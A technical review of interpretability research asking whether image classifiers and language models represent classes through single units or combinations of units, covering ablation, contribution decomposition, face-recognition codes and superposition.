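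Whether a unit meets the 0.15 threshold also depends on how confident the classifier was initially. With only two classes, a margin of *m* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m). If the margin is 2, the probability is 0.88, and lowering the margin by 1 reduces the probability by 0.15. If the margin is 6, the probability is 0.998, and the same reduction requires lowering the margin by 4.3. The Border collie could therefore depend on single units as much as the pug does and still have no relevant units, because its margins are larger. Its low correlations with other breeds could have the same cause, since tiny changes in probability may be mostly noise.

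Meyes and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation in their small networks trained on greyscale images. Classes with more errors before ablation tended to lose more accuracy after it, with a rank correlation of 0.6 for the Japanese characters and 0.48 for the clothing. With only ten classes in each network, neither correlation was statistically significant.

To find out what the units respond to, Wehrheim and colleagues trained a second model to outline nine parts of a dog, such as the ears, snout and legs. They measured each part's area, brightness, smoothness, shape and angle. A few units changed mainly one part, such as the legs or the ears, while others changed the snout, ears and head together. For each measurement, effect sizes across all units formed a continuous, roughly bell-shaped distribution. They infer that several units may represent each feature jointly. Part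 of this overlap could come from the generator, which may be unable to lengthen a dog's snout without also changing its head.

### Units that breeds share and units that tell them apart

A unit can be relevant to two breeds without helping to tell them apart. The margin formula implies that changing a unit's activation shifts the margin between two classes by the change times the difference between the classes' weights on that unit. The table shows how three margins change when the activation of each of two invented units falls by 2.

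| Unit | Weight for pug | Weight for Chihuahua | Weight for tabby cat | Pug over cat | Chihuahua over cat | Pug over Chihuahua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's nose | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Short snout | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | +2 | −4 |

The nose unit helps the classifier recognise both pugs and Chihuahuas as dogs, but it adds equally to both breeds' scores and so doesn't affect the difference between them. The snout unit helps tell the two breeds apart. Both units can count as relevant to both breeds because the researchers varied each activation over its whole range. Lowering the snout unit's activation makes a pug less recognisable, and raising it makes a Chihuahua less recognisable. The unit that affected four breeds could therefore be one that helps recognise them all as dogs or one that helps tell them apart.

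In the same supplement, unit 1113 was highly relevant to the Chihuahua but not to the Weimaraner. Wehrheim and colleagues suggest that such differences can reveal the concepts a classifier uses to distinguish classes. Unit 1113 is a reasonable candidate for distinguishing these two breeds, but it might instead separate Chihuahuas from some third class and have little effect on the margin between the two. The weights of ResNet-50's last layer would show which is the case. If unit 1113 has a larger weight for the Chihuahua than for the Weimaraner, its activity favours the Chihuahua, and the formula gives the exact amount for any image.

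A high overlap between the channels active for two classes doesn't show which channels separate them. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) lists the most active channels in a layer for each image. It measures the overlap between two images by dividing the number of channels on both lists by the number on at least one. In InceptionV3, another ImageNet classifier, tiger sharks and white sharks had a high overlap, as did bison and oxen. Two channels in a late layer were consistently active for tiger sharks but not for the other classes loaded into the tool. These two are better candidates for separating the sharks than the many channels that both kinds activate, but a shared channel can also separate them if its weights for the two classes differ.

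The same tool showed that a single class can have more than one pattern of activity. Images of oxen formed two clusters, one of musk oxen and one of bulls. The classifier may therefore use partly different channels for each kind of ox, much as different units responded to different 1s in an earlier example.

### From a pug to a Chihuahua

Wehrheim and colleagues also changed many units together. Starting from the activations for a pug, they searched for a small change that would turn the picture into a Chihuahua, and stopped when the classifier labelled the new picture accordingly. The search tried to maximise

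s_Chihuahua − 0.6 s_pug + 10 × (similarity between the old and new latent codes).

With a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.6, the first two terms would be the margin of Chihuahua over pug. The lower coefficient keeps evidence shared by both breeds from cancelling completely. The nose unit in the table has a weight of 1.5 for both breeds, so raising its activation by 1 doesn't change the margin but increases the first two terms by 1.5 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.6. Some of the changes may therefore make the picture more dog-like in general without making it more like a Chihuahua than a pug.

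As the pug turned into a Chihuahua, its ears grew steadily, while the brightness levelled off after the label changed. When a Border collie turned into a Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the point where the label changed. The probability of the new breed rose abruptly at that point, even though the pictures on either side of it looked almost the same. The probability can rise this way without any single feature switching on suddenly, because in the two-class formula, moving the margin steadily from −2 to 2 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

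The change from Chihuahua to pug was spread over more units than the changes between some other pairs, although similar breeds might be expected to differ in only a few. This could mean that the classifier tells the two breeds apart by many small pieces of evidence, which would be a distributed code. The method could also have caused the spread, because the researchers measured the change after redrawing the picture and running it through the classifier again. Redrawing the ears would change the activation of every unit that responds to ears.

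All these results come from generated pictures and the last hidden layer. Wehrheim and colleagues say their approach isn't yet ready for real photographs.

### Measuring what each channel contributes

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, examined earlier layers of ResNet-50 as well, and used real photographs. They used their method, CODEC, to look for channels that act together on the output rather than channels that are active together.

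The first step is to measure each channel's contribution to the highest class score. In the last hidden layer, a unit's contribution to a score is just its activation times its weight. Further back, its effect depends on what the later layers do, so the researchers used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank baseline image and moves to the real photograph in small steps, in this case ten. At each step, the researchers calculated how sensitive the score was to an activation and multiplied this by the change in the activation. The contribution of activation *j* is the sum over the steps:

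C_j = Σ (sensitivity of the score to h_j) × (change in h_j).

With enough steps, the contributions in a layer add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score. The researchers summed the contributions over all positions in each channel. They repeated this for 50,000 photographs and for selected blocks throughout the network.

A highly active channel can contribute nothing to the score, or even lower it. In every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was, and the number of channels making most of the contributions fell in later layers. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others, but this tendency weakened with depth.

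The highest score is a limited target for studying similar breeds because it includes evidence that the breeds share. If the classifier labels a photograph as a pug, the evidence that a pug shares with a Chihuahua counts in full. Melander and colleagues also tried subtracting the second-highest score from the highest, which cancels the evidence shared by those two classes, and found that the contributions were about as concentrated as before. Their main removal experiments used only the highest score, so the groups they found may mix general evidence for dogs with evidence for a particular breed.

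### Finding channels that contribute together

The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from only a few active components. The input is the list of channel contributions for one photograph. Each component, which the researchers call a mode, is a list of weights over the channels, and channels with high weights in the same mode tend to contribute together. The autoencoder had three times as many possible modes as channels and did not receive the class labels.

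The reconstructions explained 85% of the variance in the contributions on average. A second autoencoder, trained on activations, explained 84%, so any advantage of the contribution modes in later tests is unlikely to come from better reconstruction.

Melander and colleagues then measured how closely each mode followed each class by correlating the mode's strength across the 50,000 photographs with a variable that was 1 for the class and 0 for everything else. Contribution modes followed classes more closely than single channels did, and more closely than activation modes did, especially in intermediate layers.

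A joint code would produce this last result, but so would averaging. Suppose ten channels each have a correlation of 0.3 with "pug" and the rest of their variation is independent. Their average then has a correlation of about 0.7 with "pug". The comparison therefore shows that reading several channels is better than reading one, but not that the classifier requires them together.

The researchers also traced modes back to the pixels. In an intermediate layer, two modes that correlated with violins picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs from other classes. The modes therefore seem to represent parts that several classes share, and violin may be one of the classes in which these parts occur together, much as snow and mountains together identify a ski resort.

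### Removing a group and keeping only that group

For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode most correlated with it and ranked the channels by their weights in that mode. They removed the top channels to test whether they were necessary, and kept only those channels to test whether they were sufficient.

The main example is the black widow spider. Removing 2% of the channels in a layer, chosen from the two modes most correlated with this class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. The later blocks of ResNet-50 have 1,024 or 2,048 channels, so 2% would be about 20 or 41. That is close to the 20 units that mattered most to each class in Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, but CODEC identified its channels without removing any.

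Groups based on contributions also worked better than groups based on activations. Eliminating the target class required removing fewer channels, and the damage was more specific to that class. Varying the autoencoder's settings had little effect on this specificity.

The removals became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may represent meaning differently from that point on. If they number the blocks from 0, as they do in some of their plots, this is also where ResNet-50 goes from 512 to 1,024 channels. Removing a fixed percentage then means removing twice as many channels, so the comparison is worth repeating with a fixed number.

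The specificity may also be less fine-grained than the black widow example suggests. The researchers' broader tests compared each target class with a randomly chosen class. ImageNet has only five other kinds of spider, so a random class would be a spider about once in 200 draws. A group that represented spiders in general could therefore look specific to black widows in that test. The useful test for a joint code is to compare the black widow with other spiders, or the pug with the Chihuahua.

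Melander and colleagues tested dogs as a single category. They combined every mode whose correlation with dogs was above 0.2 and removed the top channels of the combined mode. In the last few blocks, this eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and left other classes largely unaffected. Removing channels that encode features common to all dogs would have this effect, because the network could then mistake any breed for a cat or a fox. But the combined group may also have included channels for particular breeds, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the network mistook a pug for a Chihuahua or for something other than a dog.

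The tests that kept only the selected channels are harder to interpret. With only the black widow channels, the network classified black widows accurately and failed on other classes, but a network that labelled every image "black widow" would get the same result. Keeping only the dog channels likewise preserved accuracy on dogs and reduced accuracy on everything else to nearly zero. These results show that the channels are enough to label images of the class correctly. Showing that they are enough to recognise the class would also require counting how often the network gives that label to other images, as Bau and colleagues did for ski resorts.

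### Conjunction or added evidence

Integrated gradients can give identical contributions to units that are all needed, units that each add evidence and units that can substitute for each other. Suppose *u* and *v* are both 0 for the baseline image and both 1 for the photograph, and rise together in between. The table compares three ways a later layer might combine them. ActGrad is a simpler measure that multiplies a unit's activation by the score's sensitivity to it, using only the values at the photograph.

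| Output | Contribution of each unit | ActGrad of each unit | Drop without one unit | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: ReLU(u + v − 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds them: (u + v)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs either: 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three outputs rise from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients divides the increase equally between the units because the contributions must add up to the total. CODEC would place *u* and *v* in the same group in each case. ActGrad distinguishes the cases and matches the effect of removing one unit. Melander and colleagues calculated both measures and found similarly sparse patterns, but channels where they disagree could be good places to look for conjunctions and backups.

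In all three cases, removing both units also eliminates the output and keeping both preserves it, so only removing part of the group can distinguish the cases.

The number of channels removed before accuracy falls is informative, but it also depends on the margin between the correct breed's score and the best rival's. Suppose ten channels each add 1 to the score for "pug", and the best rival has a score of 8.5. Removing one channel leaves the pug ahead by 9 to 8.5, but removing two puts it behind, so almost all of the channels seem necessary. Now suppose the experimenter keeps only some of these ten and removes everything else in the layer. This also removes most of the evidence for the rivals, so the best rival's score might fall to 0.5, and a single pug channel would then be sufficient. The first test therefore suggests a conjunction and the second suggests a set of backups, even though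 the channels' contributions are simply added together in both.

The black widow result therefore shows that a small group of channels matters a great deal to one class, but it doesn't show that the class depends on a conjunction within that group. A better test would be to calculate the margin excess, over a fixed rival, for each of the 190 pairs of the top 20 channels.

This excess is always zero in the last hidden layer because each margin is a weighted sum. A breed can still have a conjunctive code there if it needs different units to outscore different rivals, as the 9 did in the loop-and-stem network.

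CODEC also misses conjunctions that require a channel to be off, such as identifying an 8 by a loop without a stem, because a ReLU channel that is off in both the baseline image and the photograph contributes nothing. Melander and colleagues also built the groups from positive contributions alone.

### The same questions in vision transformers

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to the vision transformer ViT-B. Contributions were again concentrated in fewer units than activations were, and removing groups chosen by contribution again affected the target class more specifically. The effects were weaker overall than in ResNet-50. Much of the information bypasses each block through a direct connection, so removing all the feed-forward units or all the attention heads in one block lowered accuracy by only about 10%.

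Activity and contribution differed clearly in the transformer. In its main stream of features, modes based on activations corresponded to the classes more closely than modes based on contributions. But in the later half of the network, removing the activation modes harmed other classes more than the target class. Some of the most active features for a class may therefore lower its score. The researchers compare these features to inhibitory neurons, which can carry information about a feature while suppressing the response to it.

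For each class, Wang and colleagues counted how often each feed-forward unit appeared in their paths for the 50 test images, where each path had one unit per layer. They then compared the counts between classes. Classes with similar meanings tended to have similar counts, much as the Chihuahua and the pug had similar relevant units in ResNet-50. We can't tell from the counts whether the shared units identify a broad category such as "dog" or separate its members.

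Their joint score is also a poor measure of the units' combined contribution. It multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the sensitivities, so a very active unit with no influence can raise it. Suppose two units have activations of 1 and 3, and the probability of the correct answer rises by 0.2 times the first unit's activation and doesn't depend on the second's. Raising both activations from zero to these values adds 0.2 to the probability, but the score is (1 + 3) × (0.2 + 0) = 0.8. In the largest model, the average score was 1.0086, although no probability can change by more than 1.

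The interventions are more reliable because they measure the model's answers directly. Doubling the chosen units raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points in ViT-B-16 and by 7.3 in MAE-B-16, while doubling the most active unit in each layer lowered it by 0.3 and 1.0 points. Wang and colleagues used the correct label to choose the path for each image, so some improvement is unsurprising. Doubling also doesn't test whether a unit is necessary, since an unnecessary unit can still raise the correct answer's probability.

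They also tested whether a small set of units was sufficient. For each class, they used 40 images to choose the top units in each layer and tested the model on the remaining ten. Keeping only five feed-forward units in each of 12 layers gave 54.1% accuracy. Choosing the five most active units instead gave 53.2%. Activity was a much worse guide than the joint score in the removal tests but almost as good here, possibly because the attention heads and direct connections stayed in place and let the model do much of the task without the chosen units.

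The choice of units depended on the true class of the test images, which makes the 54.1% hard to interpret. Keeping the pug units could push the model towards the answer "pug", and this would count as success because the test images were all pugs. One control would be to keep the pug units and test the model on images of Chihuahuas. If it classified them as pugs, the units would be producing the label without distinguishing the breeds.

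### Counting confusions between two classes

Few published experiments remove units and then count how often a network confuses two named classes. Most report how much accuracy each class loses, as Zhou and colleagues did for bedrooms and youth hostels. Visser and colleagues came closer with their 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, but they removed mixtures of units and measured the margin between the two classes instead of counting wrong labels. The CLIP experiment tested two easily confused classes, doctors and nurses, but it removed attention heads rather than single hidden units.

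An audio experiment shows one possible way to test shared units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes removing 22 units that were specific to both anger and happiness from a model that recognises emotions in speech. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed only slightly for the others, while removing random units had smaller, more scattered effects. The shared units therefore mattered for recognising both emotions, but the drops in accuracy don't show whether the model began to classify anger as happiness. If the units carried only evidence common to both, one would expect the model to choose some other emotion more often.

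A second test removed 26 units shared by classical music and jazz. Accuracy rose for country and pop, which suggests that these units had been causing mistakes on other genres. Measuring accuracy only on the classes that units seem to encode can therefore miss part of the effect of removing them.

ResNet-50's last hidden layer would suit the missing test for dog breeds, because the margin formula gives the exact effect of removing any of its 2,048 units on each pug photograph's margin over the Chihuahua. One could remove the units that contribute most to this margin and count how many pugs the network then classifies as Chihuahuas. As a control, one could remove units that contribute strongly to both breeds' scores but whose contributions cancel in the margin. The network should then misclassify pugs as cats or other animals more often than as Chihuahuas.

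With only 50 test photographs of pugs, each changed prediction moves the result by two percentage points. Recording the margins as well would reveal smaller effects. In earlier layers, where the effects of units need not add up, the experimenter would also have to remove pairs or larger groups of units. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) may offer a way to avoid testing every combination. It defines a probability distribution over units and uses it to infer how much they contribute to a task. For dog breeds, the task would have to be telling a pug from a Chihuahua, because a distribution based on overall accuracy would favour units that help with many classes.

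## Whether single units or combinations carry the meaning

Human faces look even more alike than dog breeds do, and a face-recognition network may have to distinguish thousands of them. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) tested how much single units contribute to this. They ran 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people through a convolutional network trained to identify faces, and recorded the 512 units of its last hidden layer. They then measured how well random subsets of these units, some as small as two, distinguished people, drawing 50 subsets of each size.

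The score for each sample of units was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. In face recognition, the AUC is usually the probability that two photographs of the same person match better than photographs of two different people. With all 512 units the AUC was close to 1, and it hardly fell until only 16 units remained.

| Units kept | AUC | Strangers who would match better than the right person |
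|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | about 180 |
| 4 | 0.80 | about 710 |
| 2 | 0.72 | about 990 |

The last column is for a hypothetical search through one photograph of each of the 3,531 people. Two random units do much better than chance at comparing a pair of photographs, but they are nearly useless for finding a person in such a search.

Every unit helped to separate people. Differences between people accounted for 69.1% of the variation in activation for the average unit, and at least 65.7% for every unit. There were only about six photographs per person, so chance alone would produce about 16%, but correcting for this leaves about 63% for the average unit.

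Parde and colleagues found that gender accounted for only 0.45% of the variation in an average unit, and viewpoint for 0.20%. Yet a weighted sum of all 512 units gave the right gender for 91.1% of the photographs, and another weighted sum predicted how far the head was turned to within 7.35 degrees. Combining weak evidence from many units is enough to explain these results. If the units were independent and had bell-shaped activations, an average unit would get the gender right about 53% of the time, and all 512 together about 94% of the time. For viewpoint, 32 such units would explain only about 6% of the variation, and in the study, predictions from 32 units were no better than chance.

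### Why any sample of units will do

Accuracy didn't depend on which 16 units were in the sample, so the information about identity must be spread over the whole layer. If identity depended on ten special units out of the 512, almost three quarters of random samples would contain none of the ten, and most of the others would contain only one. Accuracy would then be near chance for most samples and much higher for a few.

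In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, by contrast, each class depended mostly on 20 particular units out of 512. The difference may come partly from the tests. The scene classifier's output weights stayed fixed when units were missing, whereas a face system can compare two photographs directly using whatever units remain.

Correlations between pairs of units centred on zero, and 95% were weaker than 0.17, so the success of random samples can't be explained by the units being copies of one another. Parde and colleagues therefore call the units non-redundant, but the layer has far more information than it needs. Identifying one person from 3,531 takes 11.8 bits, and a unit in which identity explains 63% of the variation provides about 0.72 bits, again assuming bell-shaped activations. If the units vary independently for a given person, at least 16 are needed, and the layer has about thirty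 times as many. It can lose half its units with little effect, even though no two are duplicates.

The researchers also used principal component analysis to find directions in the layer and rank them by how much of the variation in the activations they capture. A direction is a weighted mixture of units, and a single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. Identity lay mostly along the first 150 directions, gender along those from about 150 to 200, and viewpoint along later ones. Each unit mixed all three. They conclude that the meaning of such a code is in its directions and can't be read from single units.

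This goes a little too far, because they tested the units only for identity, gender and viewpoint. A unit that responded to thick eyebrows would have a plain meaning, but it would still correlate strongly with identity and weakly with gender and viewpoint, since eyebrows differ between people and are harder to see from the side.

### Storing more features than units

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, is one reason why directions might be easier to understand than units. Take a layer of four units that stores six features, one for each pair of units:

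- cats activate units 1 and 2
- cars activate units 1 and 3
- lamps activate units 1 and 4
- three other features use the remaining pairs

The images that most activate unit 1 would show cats, cars and lamps. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. But the sum of units 1 and 2 is 2 for a cat and at most 1 for any other single feature, so the top images for this sum would all be cats. This code is conjunctive, like the earlier one that stored ANDs as pairs of units.

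The same thing can happen with mixtures of many units. Two features don't affect each other's readings if their directions are exactly perpendicular, but a layer of 512 units can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Far more directions can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so each feature interferes slightly with the readings of the others, as in the small networks with shared codes.

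If superposition is common in image classifiers, the top images for the right combinations should look more alike than the top images for single units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested this prediction with an automatic score. For a unit or direction *u*, they took the five images that activate it most and computed

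II(u) = average of sim(x_j, x_k) over pairs of these images,

where sim measures how alike two images are. Their main version of sim compares the activations that the two images produce in another trained classifier.

They checked this way of comparing images against the judgements of people who had tried to predict which images activate units in a ResNet-50. Agreement was fair in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71, and worse in later ones. They therefore studied an early layer of 256 units in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used K-means clustering to sort images into groups with similar activations, and took the centre of each group as a direction.

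The cluster directions scored higher (better) than the single units, whichever layer of the second classifier was used for comparison. They averaged −0.0159, against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The scale is arbitrary, so these figures don't translate into a practical advantage. The researchers also had a program predict which of two images would activate a unit or direction, and its predictions were again better for the directions. This advantage was largest when the program compared images by average colour and smallest when it compared them by class label, so it is weakest on the question of how a network represents classes.

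Klindt and colleagues then applied the method to three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain and reached largely the same conclusions. They call the effect "feature synergy" because a sparse combination can be more interpretable than any of its members. This differs from synergy measured in bits, because the score reflects how similar some images look, not how much information the units carry about a target.

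Combinations can score higher than single units even without superposition. In the loop-and-stem network, the images that most activate the loop unit are 8s and 9s, while the images with the highest summed activation of the loop and stem units are all 9s. The combination would therefore score higher even though each unit has one clear meaning. K-means makes this more likely because it starts from groups of images that already have similar activations on many units. Running the method on a network whose units are known to have one meaning each would show how much of the advantage remains.

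### Asking people what they see

An automatic score is only a substitute for human judgement. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three online experiments. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

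Half the participants saw images for single units and half saw images for elements of a learned dictionary. To build a dictionary, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated a unit and recorded the activations of the whole layer. They then approximated each image's activations as a sum of ten patterns:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ.

Each row of A holds the activations for one image, each column of D is one pattern over the units, and Z gives the strength of each pattern in each image. None of the values can be negative, which suits ReLU activations. Each of 80 units in a ResNet-50 and 80 in a VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, was paired with the pattern that was most often the strongest in that unit's top images.

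| Experiment | Network | Single units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer without seeing the pattern. If the nine images showed monkeys and the contrasting ones didn't, participants could just pick the monkey. The second and third experiments took the contrasting images from the same or related categories. Colin and colleagues say that this only partly solved the problem.

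The results of the second experiment imply that participants saw the pattern in 52% of trials with single units and 70% of trials with dictionary elements, assuming they guessed whenever they couldn't see it. Combinations were therefore substantially easier to understand, though single units were often understandable too. Dictionary elements became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while single units showed no significant trend.

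By a measure much like ActGrad in the previous section, the dictionary elements mattered about as much to the network's decisions as the units did in ResNet-50, and slightly more in VGG-16.

These elements weren't small groups of units. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each one was with a score that is 1 if an element consists of a single unit and 0 if it is spread evenly over all *p* units in the layer. For an element spread evenly over *m* units, the score is

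(√p − √m) / (√p − 1).

The averages were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer of 256 units, an element spread evenly over about 100 units would score 0.40, one spread over about 86 would score 0.45, and one spread over two would score 0.97. Real elements have uneven weights, so a few units may dominate, but the typical element looks more like a distributed code than a conjunction of two or three units. The researchers take ResNet-50's lower score as a sign of more superposition. This agrees with the human results, in which ResNet-50's dictionary elements were clearer than VGG-16's but its units were not.

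### A conjunction inside one unit

A single unit can also represent a combination of features. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described units by logical formulas such as "water and not blue". They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, using images in which people had labelled objects, colours and other concepts region by region. For each unit, they searched for the formula that described the regions best matching those where the unit was active.

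Their score is the area where the formula is true and the unit is active, divided by the area where at least one of these holds. Suppose a unit is active in 80 regions, of which 50 show water that isn't blue, 5 show blue water and 25 show something else. The images contain 100 regions of water in total, 60 of them not blue. "Water" then scores 55/125 = 0.44, and "water and not blue" scores 50/90 = 0.56, so the second formula describes the unit better.

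If two units in an earlier layer detect water and blue, each with an activation of 0 or 1, then a later unit that computes ReLU(water − blue) is active only for water that isn't blue. The earlier layer represents this combination by the joint state of two units and the later layer by a single unit, so whether the code is conjunctive or local depends on the layer.

The formulas don't show whether units are polysemantic. Allowing longer formulas can never worsen the fit on the same images, because the search can always keep the shorter one. The formulas may also contain "or", so "cat or car" would accurately describe a unit that responds to two unrelated things.

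### The case for single units

The most direct challenge to superposition in image classifiers is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata argues that a network's units are its natural building blocks and that researchers misread the evidence against this view. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped publish some of that evidence.

The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to pointed flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes inhibit it. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.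 Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reported that a later revision of the essay still described the first unit as detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Another example seemed to show that InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over several unrelated dog units, from which later units could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses this combination. If that's true, it is a serious objection, because a pattern that only an observer can detect isn't part of how the network classifies images.

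Hardly any units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, and retrained the network with later improvements while keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, a single unit might cover many kinds of car, while in larger ones the different kinds had their own units. Under superposition, one would expect unrelated things to share units in the smaller networks.

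The argument therefore extends to image classifiers, but the highest figures come from one modified architecture, and ResNet-50 and VGG-16 may differ. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also gives contrary evidence from the original InceptionV1, reporting that sparse autoencoders split some mixed units in its early layers into parts with one meaning each.

Cammarata's account suggests another way to interpret the experiments with people. A participant who saw cats and cars together might look for a common object, miss the V shape and choose the wrong image. A dictionary element that picked out only the cats would be easier to recognise, even if later layers treated the two kinds of V shape alike. Deciding which description is better would require changing the cat and car parts of the unit's activity separately and seeing whether later layers respond differently.

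### Evidence from language models

Most of the other recent evidence for single units comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's activation, so a unit with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. The ReLU units in most of this report's image classifiers have no negative side, so the estimate doesn't directly apply to them.

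In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI found only 1.7% of units in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Part of the rise to 90% comes from changing the model, and thezvi warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled units from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Some of that increase may still reflect a looser standard. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single-meaning unit too loosely, IBTimes UK reported.

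Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of units in another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a unit's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Most units had a single role or one dominant role, though the researchers acknowledge that some are "genuinely polysemantic". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that hidden units are as sparse a set of features as those learned by sparse autoencoders. This weakens one reason for replacing units with learned combinations, though again only in language models.

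*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a language model's units and what those units add to its output. In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A unit whose inputs seem unrelated can therefore still have a clear effect on the output.

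The same comparison would be easy in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, where a unit's outgoing weights show which class scores it raises and are the same for every image. If the classes with the largest weights were all pointed objects, the description "V-shape" would fit the unit's effect as well as its inputs.

### A clear meaning may not decide a class

A class can have a conjunctive code even in a network where every unit is easy to describe. Even if Cammarata is right about the V-shape unit, its activity alone can't distinguish an image of a cat from one of a car. Other units have to do that, perhaps by detecting fur or wheels. The loop unit in the invented digit network has as clear a meaning as a unit can have, but distinguishing a 9 from an 8 still requires the stem unit.

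A unit can also be useful without having a clear meaning. Each unit in the face network provides evidence about identity, whether or not anyone can say what it responds to. In ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues used channels' contributions to identify groups of them. Removing a group could eliminate a class, but this doesn't establish that each channel in the group has a simple meaning.

Shone and Dunlap found a similar separation for facts in language models. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, although those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. They did not establish whether the model needs several of these units together or whether the units can substitute for each other. Their result would fit redundancy or a large margin better than a strict conjunction, which would fail after the loss of one unit.

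Larger models may also use more units at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 language models must keep per word or word fragment to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of units rose about twentyfold. Describing each unit would then leave more combinations to explain as models grow.

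Nanda makes a related objection in Hindustan Times. A unit for pointed objects might do something different when active together with another unit, such as one for socks, so understanding part of what each unit does doesn't guarantee a full understanding. In an image classifier, a later unit might compute an AND of the two. One could detect this by activating the two units separately and together, and comparing the effects on each class score.

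Cammarata's networks of different sizes would be well suited to studying both what a unit means and whether it is sufficient to identify a class. In networks where one unit responds to many kinds of car, other units must distinguish convertibles from sports cars. Ablating the shared unit should then make the network misclassify cars as other objects more often than as other kinds of car. In networks where each kind has its own unit, ablating the convertible unit should mainly impair recognition of convertibles. If it doesn't, the unit may have a clear meaning and still be only one of several pieces of evidence for the class.
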